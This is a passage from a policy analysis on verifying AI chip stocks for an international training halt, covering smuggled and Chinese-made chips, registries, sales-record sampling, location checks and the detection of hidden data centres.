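|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's missing chips | About 50,000 chips | Criminal investigation; Nvidia says it identified substantially all | Disputed |
| Supermicro servers | $510 million with dates; $2.5 billion bought | Charges against three people | Buyers in China, prosecutors allege |
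| Alleged network of Chinese companies | About 240,000 chips | Press report with two unnamed sources | Unknown to the public |
| Malaysia–China trade gap | $3.2 billion in servers | Official statistics; contents inferred | Importers in China |
| C4ADS shipments | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | Trade records that name the chips | Recipients in Hong Kong and China |
| University purchases | At least 56 chips | Chinese procurement records | Universities and research institutions |
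| Shanghai rack | Probably 72 chips | Bloomberg report of a loan pledge | Shuoyao |

The cases with named owners total a few hundred chips at most, excluding any the military acquired, while those involving hundreds of thousands of chips have no public list of owners. Universities buy a few chips through public tenders, so a search of tenders will find many small purchases but miss the large private clusters that matter most in a halt.

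None of these findings proves that any chips are missing from all records. Megaspeed's 50,000 chips came closest, but Nvidia says it has since found nearly all of them. Chinese customs recorded the arrival of the servers behind the Malaysian gap, and a lender has paperwork for the Shanghai rack. If Beijing chose to declare its diverted chips in a halt, officials could start with import declarations and loan registers.

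## Older, retired and Chinese-made chips

The estimates so far rest mostly on what American companies have sold in the past few years. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other makers, so its total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 excludes chips sold earlier. It also excludes chips from most Chinese designers. The older chips add very little capacity, while the Chinese chips add more, and outsiders know much less about them.

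### Chips sold before the data begin

The Next Platform, a trade publication on data-centre hardware, could find no good public count of data-centre GPUs by model and price. Revenue allows a rough estimate, as it does for later years. According to the market research firm Counterpoint Research, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 59% to $10.2 billion in 2021, which implies about $6.4 billion in 2020. Epoch AI assumes that 75% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2022 came from chips and servers and the rest from networking. If the share was the same in 2020 and 2021, buyers spent about $12.5 billion on Nvidia's data-centre chips and servers over those two years.

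If all that money had gone to A100s, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, it would have bought 830,000 to 1.25 million of them. An A100's peak 8-bit speed is 0.315 times an H100's, so they would equal 260,000 to 390,000 H100e.

The true figure is probably lower. The A100 went on sale only in mid-2020, and Nvidia's top models don't bring in most of its revenue, according to The Next Platform. Much of the money must have gone on cheaper cards and the V100, launched in 2017. If a third of the money went on A100s and the rest on V100s, at a discounted price of around $9,500, the total would be about 160,000 H100e.

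Sales before 2020 matter even less. The Next Platform reports that the A100 earned three times as much as the V100 among the biggest cloud companies over each chip's first eight quarters. Even a million extra V100s would add only 63,000 H100e.

The number of early Google TPUs is harder to estimate, because Google has not published what it spent on them. Epoch AI puts the price of a TPUv4, a 2022 model, at about $3,400. If we assume Google spent $3 billion on TPUs before 2023, it could have bought almost 900,000 at that price. A TPUv4 has about a seventh of an H100's peak speed, so these would equal about 120,000 H100e.

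Together these figures suggest that between 200,000 and 600,000 H100e are missing from the start of Epoch's data, or 1–3% of its total. A different calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, including models from as far back as 2012, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Working back four years at that rate from the 13 or 14 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 gives just under 500,000 at the end of 2021. Growth has been faster recently, so the actual figure was probably smaller.

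The next table shows how many chips of each generation it takes to supply 100,000 H100e. The speeds and power ratings for Nvidia's chips come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Epoch's rule for chips without a faster 8-bit mode halves the V100's value.

| Chip | Launched | H100e per chip | Chips for 100,000 H100e | Power for the chips alone |
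|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.063 | 1.6 million | 475 MW |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.315 | 317,000 | 127 MW |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 100,000 | 70 MW |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2.5 | 40,000 | 40 MW |

An evader who relied on V100s would need forty times as many chips and twelve times as much electricity as one who used B200s. A100s are more practical. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 198,000 of them before the October 2022 ban, but those chips amount to 62,000 H100e, less than a tenth of Epoch's median estimate for diverted chips.

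Old hardware is a bigger problem for anyone who counts chips. According to Data Center Dynamics, the analyst firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, 42% more than in 2022. That implies about 2.6 million in 2022, but the revenue Epoch uses for roughly that year would have bought only about 900,000 A100s. Most of the others were presumably slower cards. Inspectors would keep finding them and would have to identify each one before ignoring it.

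### What happens to retired chips

Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but its totals still include chips that have left service. A company that replaces a server can move it to lighter work, sell it, strip it for spares, store it or scrap it. Each choice leaves different records, most of them private.

Unlike its first sale, a chip's disposal usually appears only in the owner's books, which track monetary value and may not list individual chips. Accountants write off a server over a fixed number of years, so a server can have no book value and still run every day. A dealer who buys used servers may sell the boards separately, and the server's serial number then no longer leads to its GPUs. A recycler that certifies it has destroyed a board gives the certificate to the customer, so an inspector would have to ask for it.

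The evidence on the second-hand market is mostly indirect. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts how often research papers mention each chip. Mentions of the A100 were flat over the year at about 15,300, compared with 9,800 for the H100 and H200, while mentions of the V100 fell by 34%. This suggests that many A100s are still in use and that V100s are falling out of use, though papers lag behind purchases and academics often use older machines. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought A100s in July 2025, five years after the chip's launch.

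The number of chips that have left their first use depends heavily on how long chips last. If they last six years, only those sold by the end of 2020 will have retired by the end of 2026, perhaps 100,000 H100e. If they last three years, all chips sold by the end of 2023 will have retired, about 2 million H100e based on Epoch's revenue and price figures plus the older sales estimated above. The low end of this range is more likely because AI chips have been scarce, giving owners good reason to keep them running.

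That will change as the large purchases of 2023 and 2024 age. Chipmakers had sold about 10 million H100e by the end of 2024, and if chips last six years, nearly all of them will be retired by 2030. If dealers and recyclers lost track of 1%, that would be 100,000 H100e, mostly in H100s and other chips that could still do serious training. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would count decommissioned chips as working ones.

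### Gaming GPUs

Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs out of its count, arguing that they are poorly suited to large AI jobs and that data-centre products have recently brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue. The revenue share is a weak argument, because gaming cards are much cheaper for their speed. The RTX 4090, which launched in 2022 at about $1,600, has roughly a third of an H100's peak speed on paper, so every million would add about 330,000 H100e to the count.

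Limited memory and slow connections are better reasons to leave gaming cards out. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, compared with an H100's 80 GB, and it lacks the fast links that let data-centre chips share a training job. Millions of people own gaming cards, so a registry that covered them would mostly track people playing games. Researchers do use the cards for smaller experiments, and mentions of the RTX 4090 in papers rose 9% in the year that Air Street Press studied.

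Professional graphics cards are harder to exclude. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has similar specifications to the Ascend 950PR, one of the main AI chips Huawei is producing this year. A rule that exempted every card outside the data-centre range could exempt hardware as fast as China's newest AI chips.

### Who makes China's chips

ChinaTalk's supply-side count includes ten Chinese makers and totals 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Most of the figures run to the end of 2025, and a few stop in mid-2025.

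| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller companies | 195,000 | 36,700 |

The companies other than Huawei have made nearly as many chips as Huawei, but those chips have less than a third as much computing capacity. Epoch's total covers only Huawei and Cambricon, so it omits about 160,000 H100e from the other eight companies.

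Publicly listed Chinese companies are the easiest to check. Cambricon's annual report lists 127,673 chips of all kinds produced in 2025 and 117,436 sold. Excluding small chips for devices outside data centres, Epoch estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025 and 25,000 in 2024. The two-year total of about 135,000 is a fifth lower than ChinaTalk's figure.

### Why nobody outside agrees on Huawei's output

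Huawei's chips are much harder to count. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts the number at 805,000. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis's work is the most detailed. Epoch's own figure is 800,000 chips, which it converts to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000–620,000. That interval is too narrow if the Commerce Department might be right, since 200,000 of Huawei's best chips at the time would be only about 150,000 H100e. Epoch suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

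McGuire says 800,000 is double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published its estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He also says the firm forecast 200,000–300,000 finished chips, but that looks like its 2026 forecast for the case where Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory.

The disagreement comes partly from components that Huawei obtained abroad. An AI chip does its arithmetic on one or more pieces of silicon called logic dies. Export rules bar TSMC from making these for Huawei, but Huawei got more than 2.9 million of them by ordering through another Chinese company, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis says the US government, TechInsights and others have examined Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and every one contained TSMC dies. A 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million chips. An analyst who counted only what Chinese factories can produce would miss all of these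 chips.

SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, can now make the dies itself, but outsiders don't know how many of them work. Blablová and Rahman report that SMIC's yield, the share of dies that are usable, is below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yield falls quickly as dies get bigger, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch, 70% of phone-chip dies of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, about 18% would work at 665 square millimetres, the size of each die in the 910C, and about 35% at 400 square millimetres, the size in this year's Ascend 950.

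Huawei moved to smaller dies with the 950, which is slower than the 910C. Epoch thinks Huawei made the change to raise yields, while McGuire thinks the slower chip could be a sign that SMIC made few or none of the earlier ones. In either case, Huawei's past output would be a poor guide to what SMIC can do. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware.

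### The memory limit

Memory now limits Huawei's output more than logic dies do. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the logic dies very quickly. In December 2024 the United States restricted HBM sales to China, but gave companies about a month to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, and that China obtained 13 million stacks in all.

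Epoch AI uses those stacks to estimate how many chips Huawei could still finish in 2026. The stacks hold 16 GB each, or 208 million GB in total. Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 166 million GB, and that Huawei had used about 122 million by the end of 2025, including the memory it lost when a fifth of its chips failed in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at 128 GB each, after losses at the same rate. If Huawei had obtained all the stacks, it could finish 540,000, so the estimate depends heavily on how Chinese companies are assumed to have shared the memory.

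Epoch's full estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. It consists of these groups:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply
- 430,000 910Cs, which use the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM, a figure Epoch calls highly speculative

Output could rise this year because of the 950PRs, although Patel and colleagues had expected it to fall. In September 2025 they forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei now sells the 950PR mainly for the part of running a model that depends least on memory speed.

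Recent news casts some doubt on the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that only 20–30% of the advanced HBM made by CXMT, China's biggest memory company, is usable, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of December. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. Without those 240,000 chips, Epoch's estimate would fall by about 120,000 H100e.

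Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei now quotes more than $37,000 for a 950DT, up 20–50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch had assumed a price of about $20,000.

Two other clues suggest that 1.5 million chips is too many. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* describes a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for this year, enough for 800,000 chips at two dies each. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue, which would be $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips or $15,000 for 800,000. Blablová and Rahman give a price of about $16,000 for the older 910B, so the smaller count fits better, though the 950PR's cheaper memory may have lowered the average price. The counts may differ because some reports are counting dies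 and others finished chips. However, the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, and Huawei may have raised its plans since the Bloomberg report.

A reasonable range for Huawei's output in 2026 is 230,000 to 1.3 million H100e. The low end assumes that Patel and colleagues' 300,000 chips were Huawei's entire output, and the high end uses McGuire's most aggressive assumption, 2 million chips. If the smaller count of 800,000 chips is right, Huawei made roughly 470,000 H100e.

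### How the parts compare with the whole

The next table sets these estimates beside the world's stock. The rows overlap, because a retired chip may be one that Epoch already counts.

| Part of the stock | Million H100e | In the 20.2 million total? |
|---|---|---|
| Sold before the data begin | 0.2–0.6 | No |
| Past first use by the end of 2026 | 0.1–2 | Mostly |
| Chinese-made, end of 2025 | 0.56–1.1 | Huawei and Cambricon only |
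| Chinese-made, end of 2026 | 0.8–2.4 | 2025 output and earlier, in part |
| All AI chips, end of 2025 | 20.2 | |
| All AI chips, end of 2026 (projected) | about 45 | |

The last Chinese row adds only Huawei's 2026 production. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips this year, or about 130,000 H100e at the speed of its current model, but Popa notes that its latest sales missed expectations as supply tightened.

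Chinese-made chips are thus probably between 2% and 5% of the world's stock, but even the low estimate exceeds the capacity of the covert project in *Plan A*. The H100e figures may overstate these chips' performance. McGuire cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as finding that a 910C does about 60% of the work of an H100, while the 910C's specifications suggest 76%.

### What only Beijing can count

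Outsiders can't track these chips, but Huawei knows how many Ascends it has finished and who bought them, and the Chinese government can require it to disclose this. The government may already have a national total. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to an official speech on the website of China's National Data Administration claiming that the country's AI computing capacity had reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million total from ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000 H100e. The total doesn't identify owners or sites, and outsiders can't tell whether it includes diverted chips.

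If China declared its chips, a rival's inspectors could use suppliers' figures to check the number made up to 2025, because TSMC knows how many dies it made for Sophgo and Samsung knows how many memory stacks it sold to Chinese customers. If China declared far fewer Ascends than those parts could have supplied, inspectors could ask where the remaining parts went. Some may never have been made into finished chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have finished 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 if it had had enough memory, about 370,000 more than it did, so it may have a large stock of dies that it could turn into working chips if it got more memory. A declaration that listed only finished chips would omit these dies.

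The outside check weakens as China replaces foreign parts. Epoch expects the foreign memory stockpile to run out this year, and half of the chips in its 2026 estimate already use no HBM. It estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100e a year with Chinese memory alone by 2028. Inspectors would need access to the wafer, memory and packaging records of SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's other suppliers to verify a declaration of those chips.

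## How many hidden chips a registry or search could find

Any government that joined a halt would have to declare its chips, and its rivals would have to check the declaration. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can follow them from fewer than twenty plants. For chips already sold, inspectors have to start with what owners and governments report, then work out whether anything is missing.

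Nuclear inspectors check separately whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. They check correctness by visiting the listed sites and confirming that the listed items are there, and completeness by looking for items the list leaves out. An inspector could find every declared chip and still not know whether undeclared buildings hold more.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but two contain no measure for finding hidden sites.

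### A first declaration that failed its test

Scher and colleagues point to arms control as a precedent. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production plants and destroyed most of them under inspection, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Both numbers include only facilities that governments declared, so they don't measure how often a first declaration leaves something out.

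In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material, which included about 90 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the equipment and waste, and their analysis pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors showed in less than a year that the inventory was wrong, but they never established how much plutonium was missing.

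Chips would be harder to check than North Korea's plutonium because they have no equivalent of the radioactive decay that let the inspectors date it. But Nvidia and its partners have records of millions of chips with serial numbers, which would make checking easier. No outside seller had a record of the plutonium, because North Korea made its own. Chips that a Chinese company makes for a Chinese state buyer are closer to the North Korean case.

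The example also shows that evidence of a gap is of limited use without access. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another party suspects. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve them, and the council's proactive decisions need consensus. If that rule covers challenge inspections, either country could block a visit to its own territory.

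### What owners would have to declare

The draft's rule that clusters above 16 H100s must move to declared sites originally counted only computing speed. In April 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the combined memory of 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters.

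The memory limit also covers many more owners of older chips. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's speed, but its larger version has the same 80 GB of memory. Under a speed limit alone, an owner could keep 50 of them undeclared. The memory limit lowers that to 16. A university with three old servers, each holding eight of these chips, would have to declare them, and inspectors would have more small sites to find.

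Large data centres could become declared sites without moving their chips, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Authorities would move clusters below about 1,000 H100e into larger buildings, and the owners would keep the chips as their property and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Anyone who wanted to transfer chips later would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

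The draft treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working until the coalition's technical body has certified their destruction, and it bans the unauthorised sale of salvaged parts. Otherwise, a dealer could write off a pallet of H100s as scrap and sell them to someone who repairs them. Governments might also buy broken chips at a reduced price. But chips that owners scrapped before the agreement began would have no certificates, and some of them would look like missing chips.

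An appendix to the draft gives a schedule for registering clusters, starting with the largest. The training times are calculated assuming 8-bit operations and 50% utilisation.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

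For every cluster size except the largest, the deadline falls around or just before the time an unregistered cluster could finish a banned run. The largest sites could finish one within hours, but governments should already know where they are.

The draft's main text gives governments 120 days to locate, list and move every covered cluster, but in the appendix's schedule, clusters of 16 to 100 H100e could take up to two years. The schedule also assumes that governments are already monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100e within their borders before the agreement starts. Without that monitoring, the deadlines for the first ten days look unrealistic.

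Scher and colleagues expect the first stages to capture most of the world's chips, because a few large sites hold most of them. They base this on a curve fitted to a dataset of AI supercomputers that covers only 10–20% of existing systems. The dataset probably underrepresents small clusters, which get less publicity, so small sites could hold a larger share of chips than the curve suggests.

### Comparing sales with declarations

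Sales records are the best way to test whether a declaration is complete. The draft would have authorities collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors could check samples instead of seeing every sale, which would protect some commercial secrets.

The samples could be small compared with the millions of chips in a large country. Suppose inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the makers' records of sales to a country and ask to see each chip. If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If 0.1% are missing, they need a sample of 3,000 for the same chance.

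Inspectors must choose which chips to check from the sales records, because choosing from the declaration would only confirm that declared chips exist. The sales records must also be complete, and the dispute over Megaspeed's missing chips shows that a chip maker's own list may be incomplete.

Chips missing for innocent reasons would make the results harder to interpret. If 2% of the chips couldn't be found because, for example, they had been resold, repaired or scrapped without a record, a sample of 3,000 would produce about 60 failures. Hiding another 0.1% would add about three, which is well within the normal variation between samples. Inspectors would have to investigate all the failures to find the hidden chips. Correcting the resale and disposal records before a halt would therefore improve the test more than drawing a larger sample.

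Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. Sales records for diverted chips end at a front company, so investigators would need information from people who handled the chips after the recorded sale to find them.

### People, money and visits

Building a data centre involves many people outside the AI industry, including electricians, cooling engineers, hardware dealers and landlords. Under the draft, authorities would interview them about the sites they have worked on. Within its own borders, a government could also pay owners to hand over chips, monitor repair shops, and run sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. Foreign inspectors could do much less of this, since few governments would let another country run stings on their territory.

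Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors at every size of cluster above the limit, but only somewhat useful to a government searching its own country. The difference makes sense, because a government has other ways to get information from its own companies, while foreign inspectors may have no other source inside a secret state project. The draft would protect and reward whistleblowers. The ratings are judgements, and nobody knows how many people would come forward in a country that treated disclosure as treason.

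Financial records deserve more attention than they get. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence. Because chips are expensive, buyers often borrow to pay for them, and lenders want to know what secures the loan, as with the loan secured on a rack in Shanghai. Insurance policies and tax returns could provide similar leads. A state that paid for chips from a secret budget would leave fewer of these records, so they are more useful for exposing companies than governments.

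All these sources produce leads, which someone must then check by visiting the building. A large data centre is easy to recognise from inside, so the difficulty is the number of visits. *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, which is comparable to the number of nuclear facilities the IAEA monitors. But it estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough for 100 H100s. Both ranges are out of date after three years of rapid construction, and the second was probably too low even in 2023.

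### Location verification

A registry would be more useful if inspectors could check a chip's location without a visit. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown, examines five ways to check a chip's location. An owner could admit inspectors, mail them the chips, show the chips on video, or use software that keeps an inventory. The chips could also determine or reveal their own location, for instance by satellite positioning or by exchanging signals with servers in known places.

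Feldgoise told Tavenner that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and signal-timing checks currently meet all four, because the others are not secure enough.

In a timing check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away, which rules out mainland China. An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

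The three researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and timing checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in all of them. Feldgoise still called the limits of timing checks serious, and he would keep inspections for following up suspicious results. The simulations rely on assumptions about smugglers, but the result probably doesn't depend on any single assumption, because it held in so many scenarios.

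The main security weakness is the key, which someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract, according to Tee and Happel in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The method would need to work on many thousands of nearly identical chips before inspectors could depend on it.

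Chips already in use could join such a scheme without new hardware. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Each owner would have to install the update. The draft agreement would encourage this by including location tracking in security and performance updates, but Scher and colleagues expect that to help mainly with private owners, not state projects.

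Even so, a refusal to install it can be informative if investigators have a list of chips. Suppose a registry contains 3 million exported chips and 2.9 million respond from plausible locations. Investigators can then concentrate on the other 100,000. Some of those would be broken, and others would be in secure buildings with no outside connection, but the search would be thirty times smaller. Without a registry, nobody would know that the 100,000 had not responded. IAPS recommended combining timing checks with a central registry for a similar reason.

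Timing checks were designed for export controls, which depend on knowing which country a chip is in. They locate a chip only to within several hundred kilometres, which is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer near Malaysia. During a halt, inspectors would need to know which building a chip is in, and the checks could not distinguish a declared data centre in Shenzhen from a warehouse across the street. The checks would also need trusted servers near the chips, so American inspectors would need China's permission to use them deep inside China.

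### US law and Nvidia's own tracking

No US law requires location verification yet, but one is close. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet released the final text of this year's. The head of an advocacy group that favours the measures gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

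The Chip Security Act, the bill in this group that deals with location, might not lead to timing checks. The version Rehman quotes lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits at the approved destination. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that regularly scheduled inspections would give owners time to prepare, and says nuclear inspectors give short notice for this reason. The objection also holds for a halt. The department has good reason to prefer timing checks because they can run at any hour.

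In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

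Nvidia went further in public on 30 November, when it announced an expanded compliance programme. It will require AI-specialist cloud companies outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It will also send inspectors to check chips in person (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia has thus adopted both methods that met the Georgetown researchers' criteria.

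Fleet Intelligence uses signal delays and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That 100,000 is less than 1.5% of the about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia's new tracking requirement for emerging overseas cloud providers should raise the share considerably, since these companies are among the biggest buyers outside the United States.

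Companies that still want to buy from Nvidia are the most likely to comply. Smugglers and their customers have already given up on official support, so the software would rarely find their chips directly. It could help indirectly by ruling out the chips of honest owners. A system run by an American company for American auditors would also be a weak basis for a treaty with China, which would want its own way to check the results and would worry about what else the software reported.

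### How small a site can searchers find?

If records don't reveal hidden chips, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what outside observers could see of buildings of three sizes, using mainly American data on ordinary buildings.

| Site size (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment | How common the equipment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² |
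| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | On 43% of commercial buildings |

The cooling towers of a site with 10,000 H100e stand out because the site fits in about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, so the estimated lower limit for finding most undisguised sites is about 10,000 H100e.

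The table is better evidence for a sharp drop between 1,000 and 100 than for one between 10,000 and 1,000, because the share of buildings with the relevant equipment is 3% in both of the larger rows. Probably far fewer than 3% of buildings as small as 2,000 square metres have cooling towers, but the data don't cover those buildings separately. Even 3% of several million buildings is far too many to visit, so satellite images would have to be combined with electricity or sales data.

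Electricity use has similar limits as a way to find hidden chips. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. Below about 1 megawatt, a data centre's electricity use looks like that of many ordinary businesses. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion, but only once inspectors are near the right building.

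The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from one computer program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts and included a small university cluster.

Four misses are too few to rule out a fairly good detection rate below 10 megawatts. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, and a better program or a trained analyst might detect more. None of the four sites was above 3.2 megawatts, so the sample also provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

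Scher and colleagues similarly think that intelligence services can probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100e. They say it is unclear whether searchers could find sites of 1,000 H100e, and that finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult. The agreement between the two papers is mild support at best, because Scher and colleagues offer a judgement and report no test of it.

The limit also depends on power, not computing capacity, so it becomes less useful as chips become more efficient. A B200 uses about 0.4 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.7 for an H100. If the power used by the rest of the equipment fell in proportion, a 10-megawatt site full of B200s would hold about 17,500 H100e. Even if searchers could find every 10-megawatt site, the largest cluster they missed could have about 75% more computing capacity than if it used H100s.

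All of this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, but they describe their work as incomplete and very uncertain, so the warning doesn't mean that such sites probably exist. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A site of 100,000 H100s would need around 100 megawatts, making it one of the largest electricity users in most regions.

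Using several methods together would improve the odds of finding hidden chips, but how much depends on who is hiding them. If two independent methods each miss half of the sites, together they miss a quarter. Against a company, satellite images and sales records are close to independent. A cheating government can interfere with sales records, the utility's data and inspectors' access at once, so these methods are more likely to fail together.

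Few estimates exist of what a full search would achieve. If it found 98.5% of chips, the AI Futures Project's figure, about 675,000 of the 45 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 would remain unfound. The MIRI team member's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 H100e is 0.02% to 1.1% of the same stock. No one has tested either figure. If searchers could find every site above 10,000 H100e, an evader would have to divide 675,000 among at least 68 sites, each with its own staff, power supply and paperwork. The evader would need only seven sites if sites of 100,000 H100e could stay hidden.

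Governments could get better evidence before any halt by testing whether analysts can find data centres whose locations the government already knows. The United States could run this test on its own territory, with sites of 1, 3 and 10 megawatts mixed among ordinary buildings, and count how many the analysts miss. The first round would show how well they find sites whose owners aren't hiding them. In a second round, owners could agree to conceal their sites, which would show how much concealment changes the result.

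## How much training the untracked stock could supply

One multiplication gives an upper bound on the training that a hidden stock of chips could do:

training compute = chips × 16-bit speed × utilisation × time

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because faults interrupt the work. At 35% utilisation, one H100 does

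10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

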